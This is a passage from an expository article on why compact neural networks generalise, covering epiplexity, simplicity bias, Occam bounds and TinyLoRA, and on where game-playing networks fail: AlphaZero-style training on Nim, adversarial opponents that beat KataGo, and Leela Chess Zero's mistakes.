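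Qiu and colleagues applied this to transformers with 100 million weights trained on text or images. The code took less than four bits per weight, compared with 32 bits in an ordinary file. Larger networks needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy, although they had up to about a hundred times as many weights. AlphaZero's network may therefore have learned much less information than its 110 megabytes can hold, but neither team applied the method to AlphaZero.

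The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. It also gets longer with every training step, even if the student later forgets what it learned. This could be a serious problem for self-play, where a network may spend many games learning to beat weak opponents and then forget much of what it learned.

The two methods usually rank data sets similarly, but the simpler one tends to give results several times as high. Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare 5 billion symbols each of web text, Lichess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, then images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues also found more structure in text than in images, and very little in random or endlessly repeating strings.

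### How far the theory supports the explanation

Finzi and colleagues prove that for some data sources, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The growth it guarantees falls far short of megabytes, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30, and doubling the amount of data adds just 1 to the logarithm. Epiplexity can therefore grow without limit, but the proof does not identify any particular source for which it does.

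Nobody has proved that a fast network needs megabytes to play chess as well as AlphaZero's. The measurements can't show this either, because there may be a much shorter program, just as fast, that nobody has found.

High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee useful skill, since it measures how much structure a network learns, not what that structure is about. Later studies have found only a loose connection between the two. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports training a separate language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on average across seven tests, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

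*PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for short programs whose output is good training data for language models. Across programs from different sources, models trained on the output of programs with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after further training, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between programs from the same search. In two of three searches, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one but led to worse predictions.

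Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, studied a formula that approximates epiplexity and can be computed quickly enough to use as a training target. They proved that two networks can get the same score even if one network's output allows perfect classification and the other's allows nothing better than guessing. Their proof applies to the approximation, not to epiplexity itself.

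A chess network trained to predict amateur games learns a lot about typical amateur mistakes, which helps little in finding the best move. AlphaZero is trained to predict the results of its own games and the moves its search explored most, so most of what it can learn relates to winning.

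## Why many tasks have compact solutions that training finds

AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games, but a new game soon reaches a position it has never seen. It can play well there only if what it learned also applies to new positions. For a small network to do this, the task must have a compact solution, and training must tend to find it among the many functions that fit the same examples.

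Even for a tiny task, the number of possible functions is enormous. A yes-or-no question about seven bits has 128 possible inputs. Each function assigns a yes or no to every input, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Once a learner has seen the right answers for 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) still fit. For each of the other inputs, half of these functions give yes and half give no.

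### The no-free-lunch theorems

A learner that treats all these functions as equally likely can only guess. In 1996, David Wolpert proved a general version of this, one of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems. If every way of labelling the data is equally likely, every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen yes-or-no examples. According to another of these theorems, every learning method does badly on some task that a different method would do without mistakes.

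Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that these theorems have little bearing on real tasks, although people often cite them as proof that each problem needs its own specially designed method. Their reason is that Wolpert's assumption makes almost all data sets random. Few strings have short descriptions, so labels picked uniformly from all possibilities almost never contain a pattern to learn.

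Real labels contain patterns, as compressing them with a trained network can show. Suppose a data set has 50,000 photographs in ten classes. A plain list of the labels takes about 166,000 bits. If describing the network takes 60,000 bits and encoding the labels with its help takes another 40,000, the total is 100,000 bits, about 66,000 fewer than the list. If the labels were random, the chance of compressing them this much would be less than 1 in 2⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰. Goldblum and colleagues used this method to compress the labels of two collections of small photographs and of most of the data tables they tried.

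They also gave such tables to small convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Each column of a table, such as a table of airline delays, became one pixel. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, yet the networks predicted the labels well. Data from very different fields therefore seem to share a kind of simplicity that one type of network can use.

Researchers probably publish data sets in which they expect to find a pattern, so these examples may be more compressible than data in general. But the same selection applies to the tasks at which people excel, because people become experts only at tasks where practice helps.

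The rules of a board game already give a short description of perfect play, but it is far too slow to use. A small network needs a solution that is both short and fast.

### The argument from physics

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) argues that the laws of physics make compact solutions common. In its example, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness. A table giving the probability that each image shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with a few million weights can tell cats from dogs.

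To explain the saving, Lin and colleagues write the probability of an observation x as e^(−H(x)) and expand H into a sum:

H(x) = h + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual measurements, and each h is a number that a full description has to include. If x consists of 1,000 readings of air pressure from a microphone, three common features of physical systems reduce the count drastically:

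| Assumption added | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| None | no limit |
| Low order: no term combines more than two readings | 501,501 |
| Locality: only neighbouring readings appear together | about 3,000 |
| Symmetry: the same numbers apply at every moment | 3 |

The third row has 3,000 terms: a constant, 1,000 single readings, 1,000 squares and 999 products of neighbours. Lin and colleagues instead give 2n for n readings, which would be 2,000. In the last row, one number remains for each type of term, and the constant can be calculated from the others because probabilities must add up to 1.

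The equations of physics usually have terms of order two to four, objects directly affect only what is next to them, and the laws are the same everywhere. Neural networks can calculate such sums cheaply because four units are enough to multiply two numbers. If each unit applies a smooth curved function σ, then for small u and v

σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v) ≈ 4σ₂uv

where σ₂ is the second derivative of σ at zero. The constant and linear parts of σ cancel out, and the squares leave (u+v)² − (u−v)² = 4uv. Dividing by 4σ₂ gives the product.

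The convolutional layers of AlphaGo Zero save weights in the same way, through locality and symmetry.

A fourth feature is hierarchy, meaning that many observations come from a series of simple steps. In a simplified account of a cat picture, the word "cat" leads to a body shape and a posture, these lead to an image of the cat, and a background completes the picture. A network with many layers can undo these steps one at a time. Doing everything in one layer can take far more units. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, or about a million for 20 numbers. A deeper network can multiply the 20 numbers in pairs, which takes 19 multiplications of 4 units each, or 76 units, plus a few that pass numbers on to later layers.

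This account seems to fit drones well. MonoRace's simulator modeled the drone's motion using equations with only 30 adjustable parameters, which may help explain why about 10,000 weights were enough to control it. The account fits chess less well, because some pieces act across the whole board.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a system with simple laws can produce very complicated data when only some of its variables are observed. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that human vision relies on high-order statistics, so recognising a dog from its pixels may not be a low-order problem. It also points out that the argument leaves open how a network finds a function that works. Lin and colleagues chose to address only which functions a small network can represent.

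### Most random networks compute simple functions

The functions that networks compute before training, when their weights are random, give a clue to what training finds. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. They randomized its weights up to ten billion times and recorded which of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions it computed each time.

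A few functions came up again and again, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the samples. If this formula holds for every function, the most common is about 10³⁸ times as likely as the rarest, but ten billion samples can confirm the formula only for the most common functions.

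The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if the string keeps repeating earlier patterns. The probability of a function f stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity K̃(f):

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the network's design.

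Functions that random weights commonly produce have short descriptions. Suppose random weights produce a certain function with a probability of 1 in 1,000. At most 1,000 functions can be at least that likely, so if you list all functions from most to least probable, this one's position is a number up to 1,000, which takes about ten bits to write. Those ten bits and a fixed program that produces the list are enough to describe the function. The evidence that some functions are common comes from the sampling, not from this argument.

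De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved a related result for very wide networks in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They considered random networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. The nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits away, which is about 5 bits when n is 1,000. In simulations, flipping bits at random changes the class after about n/3 flips, or roughly 330 for the same n. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions, the corresponding averages are one bit and two flips.

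A rough calculation shows why so many flips are needed. In units where the network's output is typically about 1, flipping one bit changes it by about 2/√n. Some flips raise the output and others lower it, so h flips change it by only about 2√(h/n) in total. That total reaches 1, enough to change the output's sign, after about n/4 flips.

"Simple" here means that small changes to the input rarely change the output, which is narrower than having a short description. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is even, is easy to describe, but random networks almost never compute it because flipping any bit changes the answer.

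Language models are also biased towards simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues used randomly initialised copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to generate ten-symbol strings made from two symbols. Strings that repeated a short pattern were exponentially more likely than irregular ones, and training on text strengthened this bias. In the larger GPT-3 models, the probability of a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. For example, the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 has the short formula (2 + i) × i, where i starts at 0.

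### Testing whether the bias matters

Random networks' bias toward simple functions might be unrelated to how well trained networks perform. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested the connection by weakening the bias. In networks whose units apply the function tanh, starting with more widely spread weights makes complex functions more likely. They again used functions of seven bits, with networks of ten layers and 40 units per layer.

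They trained each network on 64 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors than those with the weakened one. Both did badly when the target was very complex. A third learner, which picked at random from all functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

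Even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, times as likely as those of complexity 10. Such a network will almost always fit the data with a function that is too complex.

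Mingard and colleagues could also predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be without training any networks. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that a function at that level fits the training data:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ

Here m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error of the best few functions with complexity K. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples only about 0.1% of the time. The predictions closely matched the results of 1,000 training runs per condition. In this small system, the preference therefore seems to come mainly from the network's design rather than the training method.

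The evidence for larger networks is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs, and the error again rose when they spread the starting weights more widely. But they could not calculate a full prediction for tasks of this size, and a wider spread could also affect a network in other ways.

The complexity measures are another weakness. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so all these studies use substitutes. Lempel–Ziv complexity detects repetition but misses many other kinds of regularity. For images, the researchers had to switch to a measure of how often small changes to an image change its class. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures on the seven-bit functions and found that they broadly agreed, though not about every kind of pattern.

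None of these experiments involved a game or a drone. The same preference plausibly helps AlphaZero with new positions, but nobody has shown this by weakening the preference in a game-playing network. Mingard and colleagues think the preference for simplicity is only one of several that make networks successful.

### A theorem about the shortest network

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that if training always found the network with the shortest description that fits the training data, it would succeed on tasks that a short program can solve. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions, addition and comparison, and show how to turn any program in it into a neural network with a short description.

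One example is a program that tests whether a number x is prime by checking every pair of numbers from 2 to x to see whether their product is x. Suppose a learner isn't given the definition of a prime. It receives n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled as prime or not, and chooses the shortest network that gets all of them right. The probability that this network is wrong about a new number is at most a constant times (ln N)/n.

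The proof relies on the fact that only about 2ˢ networks have descriptions of up to s bits. A network that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of all numbers has at most an e^(−εn) chance of getting n random examples all right. If n is much larger than s/ε, probably none of the short networks with that much error will fit all the examples. The network built from the correct program does fit them, so the shortest network that fits is no longer than that one and is probably accurate.

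A network can get a low error here by calling every number composite, because only about one in ln N numbers is prime. To beat that error, n must be much larger than (ln N)². For N = 1 million, (ln N)² is only about 190, but the constant also matters. It grows as L³V² for a program with L statements and V variables, and L³V² is already 12,348 for seven statements and six variables. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only when N is very large.

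The theorem is about the shortest network, which nobody knows how to find efficiently. It does not apply to the networks that ordinary training finds, even if those also tend to be simple. It also assumes that every label is correct, although Chatterjee and Sudijono have a weaker result for noisy data.

### The Occam bound

A similar guarantee applies to any trained network, however it was found, as long as someone can compress it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

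test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of a description of the trained network, in a code fixed before anyone looks at the data, and n is the number of independent training examples. Test error is the expected error on new examples from the same source. This result is often called the Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

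The formula comes from dividing a small failure probability, δ, among all possible networks. Each network gets a share of δ × 2⁻ᴷ, which is smaller for longer descriptions, and the shares add up to at most δ. For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2⁻ᴷ and solving for ε gives the square root above.

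With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Length of the description | Bits per example | Largest gap between training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 325,760 bits (10,180 weights at 32 bits) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 50 million bits (6.25 megabytes) | 50 | 4.2 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last result puts no useful limit on it. The network might still work well, but its size doesn't guarantee that it will.

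Choosing a network's design hardly affects the bound. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image recognition network, close to the best of its time, whose code fits in 280 characters. They also calculate that if someone picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test images, the measured error would still be within 3.4 percentage points of the true error with 99% confidence.

The bound does not directly cover self-play. Positions from the same game resemble each other, so they are not independent examples, and the mix of positions changes as the network improves.

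### Guarantees for large models

For many years, such bounds were useless for realistic networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says researchers first obtained an informative bound in 2017, for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and later obtained them for networks trained on ImageNet and for language models. It objects that most of these bounds apply only to a compressed copy of the network, which may behave differently from the original.

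The strongest results for language models come from Qiu and colleagues, whose code records only what a student network still has to learn from its teacher. They used it for models trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common ratio for getting the most from a computing budget. The code took close to one bit per weight, or about a twentieth of a bit per token. A model with a billion weights can have a description of a billion bits and still come with a meaningful guarantee, because it is trained on 20 billion tokens.

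Larger models also had fewer bits per weight, which tightened the guarantee. When Qiu and colleagues instead trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description grew faster than its training error fell. The best guarantee came after about one pass through the data, which fits the common experience that models start to memorise text they see many times.

These guarantees cover only text prediction, and they apply to the student, not the teacher. The student's code is also shorter partly because it relies on computation, and rebuilding the student from it takes about as much work as training the student.

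### Skills that fit in a few bytes

A description can be much shorter if it only has to cover what training adds to an existing model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, and improved its score on school-level maths problems by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each.

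The method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the few directions in which W has the strongest effect. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices like W can share these numbers.

With 13 trained numbers, the model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of word problems. The size of the improvement is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their main comparison but 88.2% in a table, where the figure comes from another team. The gain is clearer on six tests of harder problems, where the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

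The type of training mattered. The model reached 91% through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each correct answer. When it learned to copy written solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, nearly all of it relevant, while copying a solution also requires learning its exact wording.

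The 26 bytes describe only the change to the model and are useless without its original weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the mathematical knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The model may also have seen similar problems in its original training. Models from another family, Llama, needed about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance.

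*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) combined this method with a version of the Occam bound. They first trained a 4-billion-weight model with a much larger set of adjustable numbers. They then used TinyLoRA to train a second copy to imitate the first, and rounded each trained number to one of five values. The bound depends only on the length of this final update, not on the larger update used to train the first copy.

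They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems each. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11% below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above the original model's accuracy. For three of the four fields, the size of the penalty implies that the update is only about a kilobyte.

The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. It also requires that the original model had not already learned from the training problems, which is hard to confirm when they come from public collections.

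### The case for long programs

Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, give almost the opposite explanation, that machine learning succeeds because it finds programs that are too long for people to write. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 estimate, based on the number of connections in the brain, that a program would need about a billion bits to converse like a person. Programmers can hardly write that much good code, 125 megabytes, by hand, but a computer can adjust that many bits to fit data.

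Hoang and Guerraoui conjecture that most problems people want to solve with real-world data need programs more than a billion bits long, even for a good approximation. They also conjecture that the shortest programs for these problems take a long time to run and can't be sped up much by doing many steps at once, which would explain why networks with many layers do better than those with few.

Hoang and Guerraoui have no measurements to support their estimate of a billion bits, and it is clearly too high for some tasks. TD-Gammon's network took up about 260,000 bits and played backgammon almost as well as a former world champion. Hoang and Guerraoui also name chess as a problem that hand-written programs have solved. The estimate is more plausible for conversation. Qiu and colleagues' codes for language models with a billion weights are about a billion bits long, although shorter ones may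 exist.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side measures something different. Hoang and Guerraoui measure the total length of the shortest program that does the task. Valle Pérez and Mingard measure how regular a network's table of answers is compared with other possible tables, and the Occam bound compares the length of the trained network with the number of examples. Morris and colleagues count only the bits added to an existing model. For example, a program of a billion bits is far too long for a person to write, but it is short compared with the 20 billion tokens it was trained on.

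The two sides also have different tasks in mind. A chess network can have a long description even though the rules of chess are short, because it has to choose a move quickly. A language model also has to store names, dates and the meanings of words, which no short set of rules would produce.

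## Simple rules the networks miss and positions where they fail

A short solution doesn't help a network if training can't find it. The game of Nim has a winning rule that fits on one line, but a program trained by AlphaZero's method played it poorly on boards far simpler than chess. Even in chess and Go, where the same method produces superhuman play, networks misjudge some positions that an amateur would get right.

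### The winning rule of Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the winning rule in 1901. To apply it, a player writes the size of each heap in binary and adds the columns without carrying, so a column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If the result, called the nim-sum, is zero, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making it zero.

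With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum looks like this:

| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Nim-sum | 010 |

Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the winning move must change only the middle digit of one heap. In the heap of 3, this turns 011 into 001, so the player reduces that heap to 1. Changing the middle digit of either of the other two heaps would add counters, which the rules don't allow.

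The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, so any move made when the nim-sum is zero makes it nonzero. The winning player can always return it to zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

### AlphaZero's method on Nim

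Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program to play Nim using AlphaZero's combination of self-play and tree search. Its network reads the board one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. They chose this design because it can, in theory, compute the winning rule. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions where the value network named the right winner |
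|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

A network could match the 90% by always predicting a win. Whatever the sizes of the four smaller heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the largest heap makes the nim-sum zero, so the player to move is winning in exactly 90% of the positions. With seven heaps, always predicting a win would be right in about 94% of positions, so a network that scores 50% on a typical sample hasn't even learned that most positions are winning.

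With five heaps, the policy network picked winning moves much more often than a random player would, but with seven it was hardly better than random.

Searching longer often didn't help. In one position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the policy gave taking eight a probability of 97.4%. The search ran more than four million simulations, about a thousand times the number of positions in the whole game, but tried the winning move only about nine times. At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy gave all moves about the same probability, and a search of the same length didn't settle on any of the three winning moves. The search did correct a mistake in a six-heap position where the policy was less confident.

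Zhou and Riis conclude that the method can't handle ten heaps, although they tested no more than seven. They also trained on far fewer games than AlphaZero did. If each of the roughly 500 rounds used 100 games, as their description suggests, a run had about 50,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. They acknowledge that other settings or network designs might do better, and they don't claim that AlphaZero's method can never learn Nim.

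### Self-play or the rule itself?

To test whether self-play caused the network's failure, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. They kept everything else the same and trained it on five heaps. The table reached about 80% accuracy, and its policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. This suggests that self-play and search produced useful training data but the network couldn't learn the pattern in it. The table's value estimates were about as accurate as the network's, but this comparison isn't very informative because always predicting a win would be 90% accurate. A table also learns nothing about positions it hasn't visited, so it wouldn't solve the problem on large boards.

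In a second test, the researchers changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player who runs out of counters loses, so the best move is always to take one counter. The original network learned this within ten rounds of training. That rules out a basic fault in the program or in how it encodes the board. But the new game is so easy that the test can't show which part of ordinary Nim causes the trouble.

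Zhou and Riis blame parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of the 1s in one column. If you can see only 99 of 100 random bits, you still have only a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether the total number of 1s is odd, because the last bit decides the answer. Seeing fewer bits is equally useless. In chess, by contrast, you can usually make a good guess about who is winning even if you can't see a few of the squares.

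This is a problem for training, which improves a network in small steps. A network that has perfectly learned the parity of 99 of the 100 bits still predicts the parity of all 100 correctly only half the time, so its error rate doesn't show that it is close to the solution. The simplicity bias of networks doesn't help either, since random networks almost never compute parity. Self-play also produces many wrong labels, and Zhou and Riis found in earlier experiments that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing at parity.

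Yet a very short program can compute parity by starting with "even" and switching its answer each time it reads a 1. So a function with a short description can still be hard to learn from examples.

### Attempts to get around parity

Riis (2024) proved in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that one restricted type of network can't play perfect Nim on boards of every size. These networks have a fixed number of layers and weights from a fixed set of values, and their size may not grow too fast with the board.

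The proof uses boards with one heap of two counters and many heaps that have one counter or none. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of two to zero if the number of single counters is even, and to one if it is odd. A network that always finds this move must compute the parity of any number of bits, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that circuits of the corresponding type can't do this. Ordinary networks don't have all the restrictions the theorem assumes and can compute parity with the right weights, so the theorem doesn't explain why training failed for Zhou and Riis.

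Riis also shows that the task can be easier if a network is given the previous position as well as the current one. If a player has just left a nim-sum of zero, their next move only has to cancel the opponent's change. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, only the last binary digit of that heap changes. Reducing the 3 to 2 changes the same digit and restores the zero. The network can find this reply by comparing the two positions, without computing the nim-sum of all the heaps.

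He tested this on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples with the correct reply marked. The network that saw two positions learned to restore the zero, while the one that saw only the current position did poorly. However, this method only keeps a win that the player already has, and can't find the first winning move from an arbitrary position.

The AI researcher John Schulman proposed another approach, feeding the heaps to a network one at a time so that it can update a running nim-sum. He reported some early experiments in which the network was given the right answers. Riis proved that a network can work this way but did not train one. In 2017, Friedman challenged researchers to build a system that discovers perfect Nim play without being told the strategy. Riis's experiments don't meet that challenge, because their training examples came from the known winning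 rule.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the game's usual starting position. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

A champion can need to know far less than an expert. Suppose a Nim board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two, after which every remaining move is forced, so a champion has to know only that one move. An expert also has to know what to do if, for example, the heap of two is still there but only 57 single counters are left. The right move then depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

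Matches and Elo ratings measure how close a player is to being a champion, but they are a much weaker measure of whether the player is an expert, because the games begin from normal starting positions or common openings. The difference matters even for programs that beat every human, since an opponent may be able to steer the game into positions that the program handles badly.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

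KataGo is a superhuman open-source Go program that learned by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to a move. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, even though amateurs can beat this opponent.

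An adversarial program beats KataGo by steering the game into positions where a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. KataGo misjudges whether this group is safe and loses it. Other strong Go programs have the same weakness. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. For the second, the researchers had KataGo and its opponent take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case that design was at fault.

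Each repair worked well against the original opponent, or nearly always beat it. The researchers then trained new opponents against the repaired programs:

| Program | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
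| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The table lists two different opponents for the December 2023 version and two for the version after nine rounds. The opponent that won 81% needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. More search therefore protects against some opponents but not all.

Most of the new opponents used variations of the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can defend against them about equally well, but training KataGo against some of them didn't reliably help it against others. The opponent that won 91% of its games exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

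The transformer's failure shows that convolutional layers aren't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training a program only against itself gives it little incentive to explore strategies it doesn't already use, but they did not test this directly. Changing the network's design may still help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues note that it handles ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still makes mistakes.

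KataGo's contributors released stronger networks in March and April 2026, according to its training website. There seems to be no published test of these networks against newly trained opponents, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness. The earlier repairs are a reason for caution, since a network can resist every known opponent and still lose to a new one.

### Correct moves that a chess network overrides

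A chess network can fail even after computing the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the Leela Chess Zero network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead, converting the intermediate results after each layer into a choice of move. In many puzzles, a middle layer's results gave the winning move, but the final layer's gave a different one.

They collected 8,648 such puzzles. Almost half end in checkmate, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice, giving up a piece to gain something more valuable. The network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead still worked in these positions, since it contained information about the winning side's later moves and that information affected its output. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

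The likely cause is a preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games because sacrifices usually lose. When the researchers adjusted the network's intermediate results to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports the explanation, but most of the puzzles have aggressive solutions, so almost any push towards aggressive play might have helped.

The study tested the network without search, and search would correct many of these mistakes. In a chess position that Zhou and Riis built to work like a small Nim game, Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but the search found the right move after looking at three positions. But in a position from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say alpha–beta search would typically find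 such a checkmate almost instantly.

### Unfamiliar chess positions

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how a chess network handles positions unlike those in its training data. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's moves in about 525 million positions. Before training, they removed all positions with extra pieces from pawn promotion, such as a third queen, and all positions where one player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network plays without search and is only about as strong as an average Lichess player, so its results don't show how a superhuman program would do.

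| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network followed the rules in most unfamiliar positions, but its choice of moves got much worse. Some of the lower scores don't necessarily reflect worse moves. At the start of a game, for example, many moves are about equally good, so the network can differ from Stockfish without making a mistake. In puzzles with one clearly best move, unusual pieces lowered the share of correct first moves only from 70.5% to 67.7%.

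The researchers also had it play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960. Its Lichess rating, however, was almost the same in both games (1,550 and 1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the ratings are similar because people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, which are less useful in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way from any starting position. Comparing the network only with people can therefore hide this weakness, because people share it.

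### What "superhuman" covers

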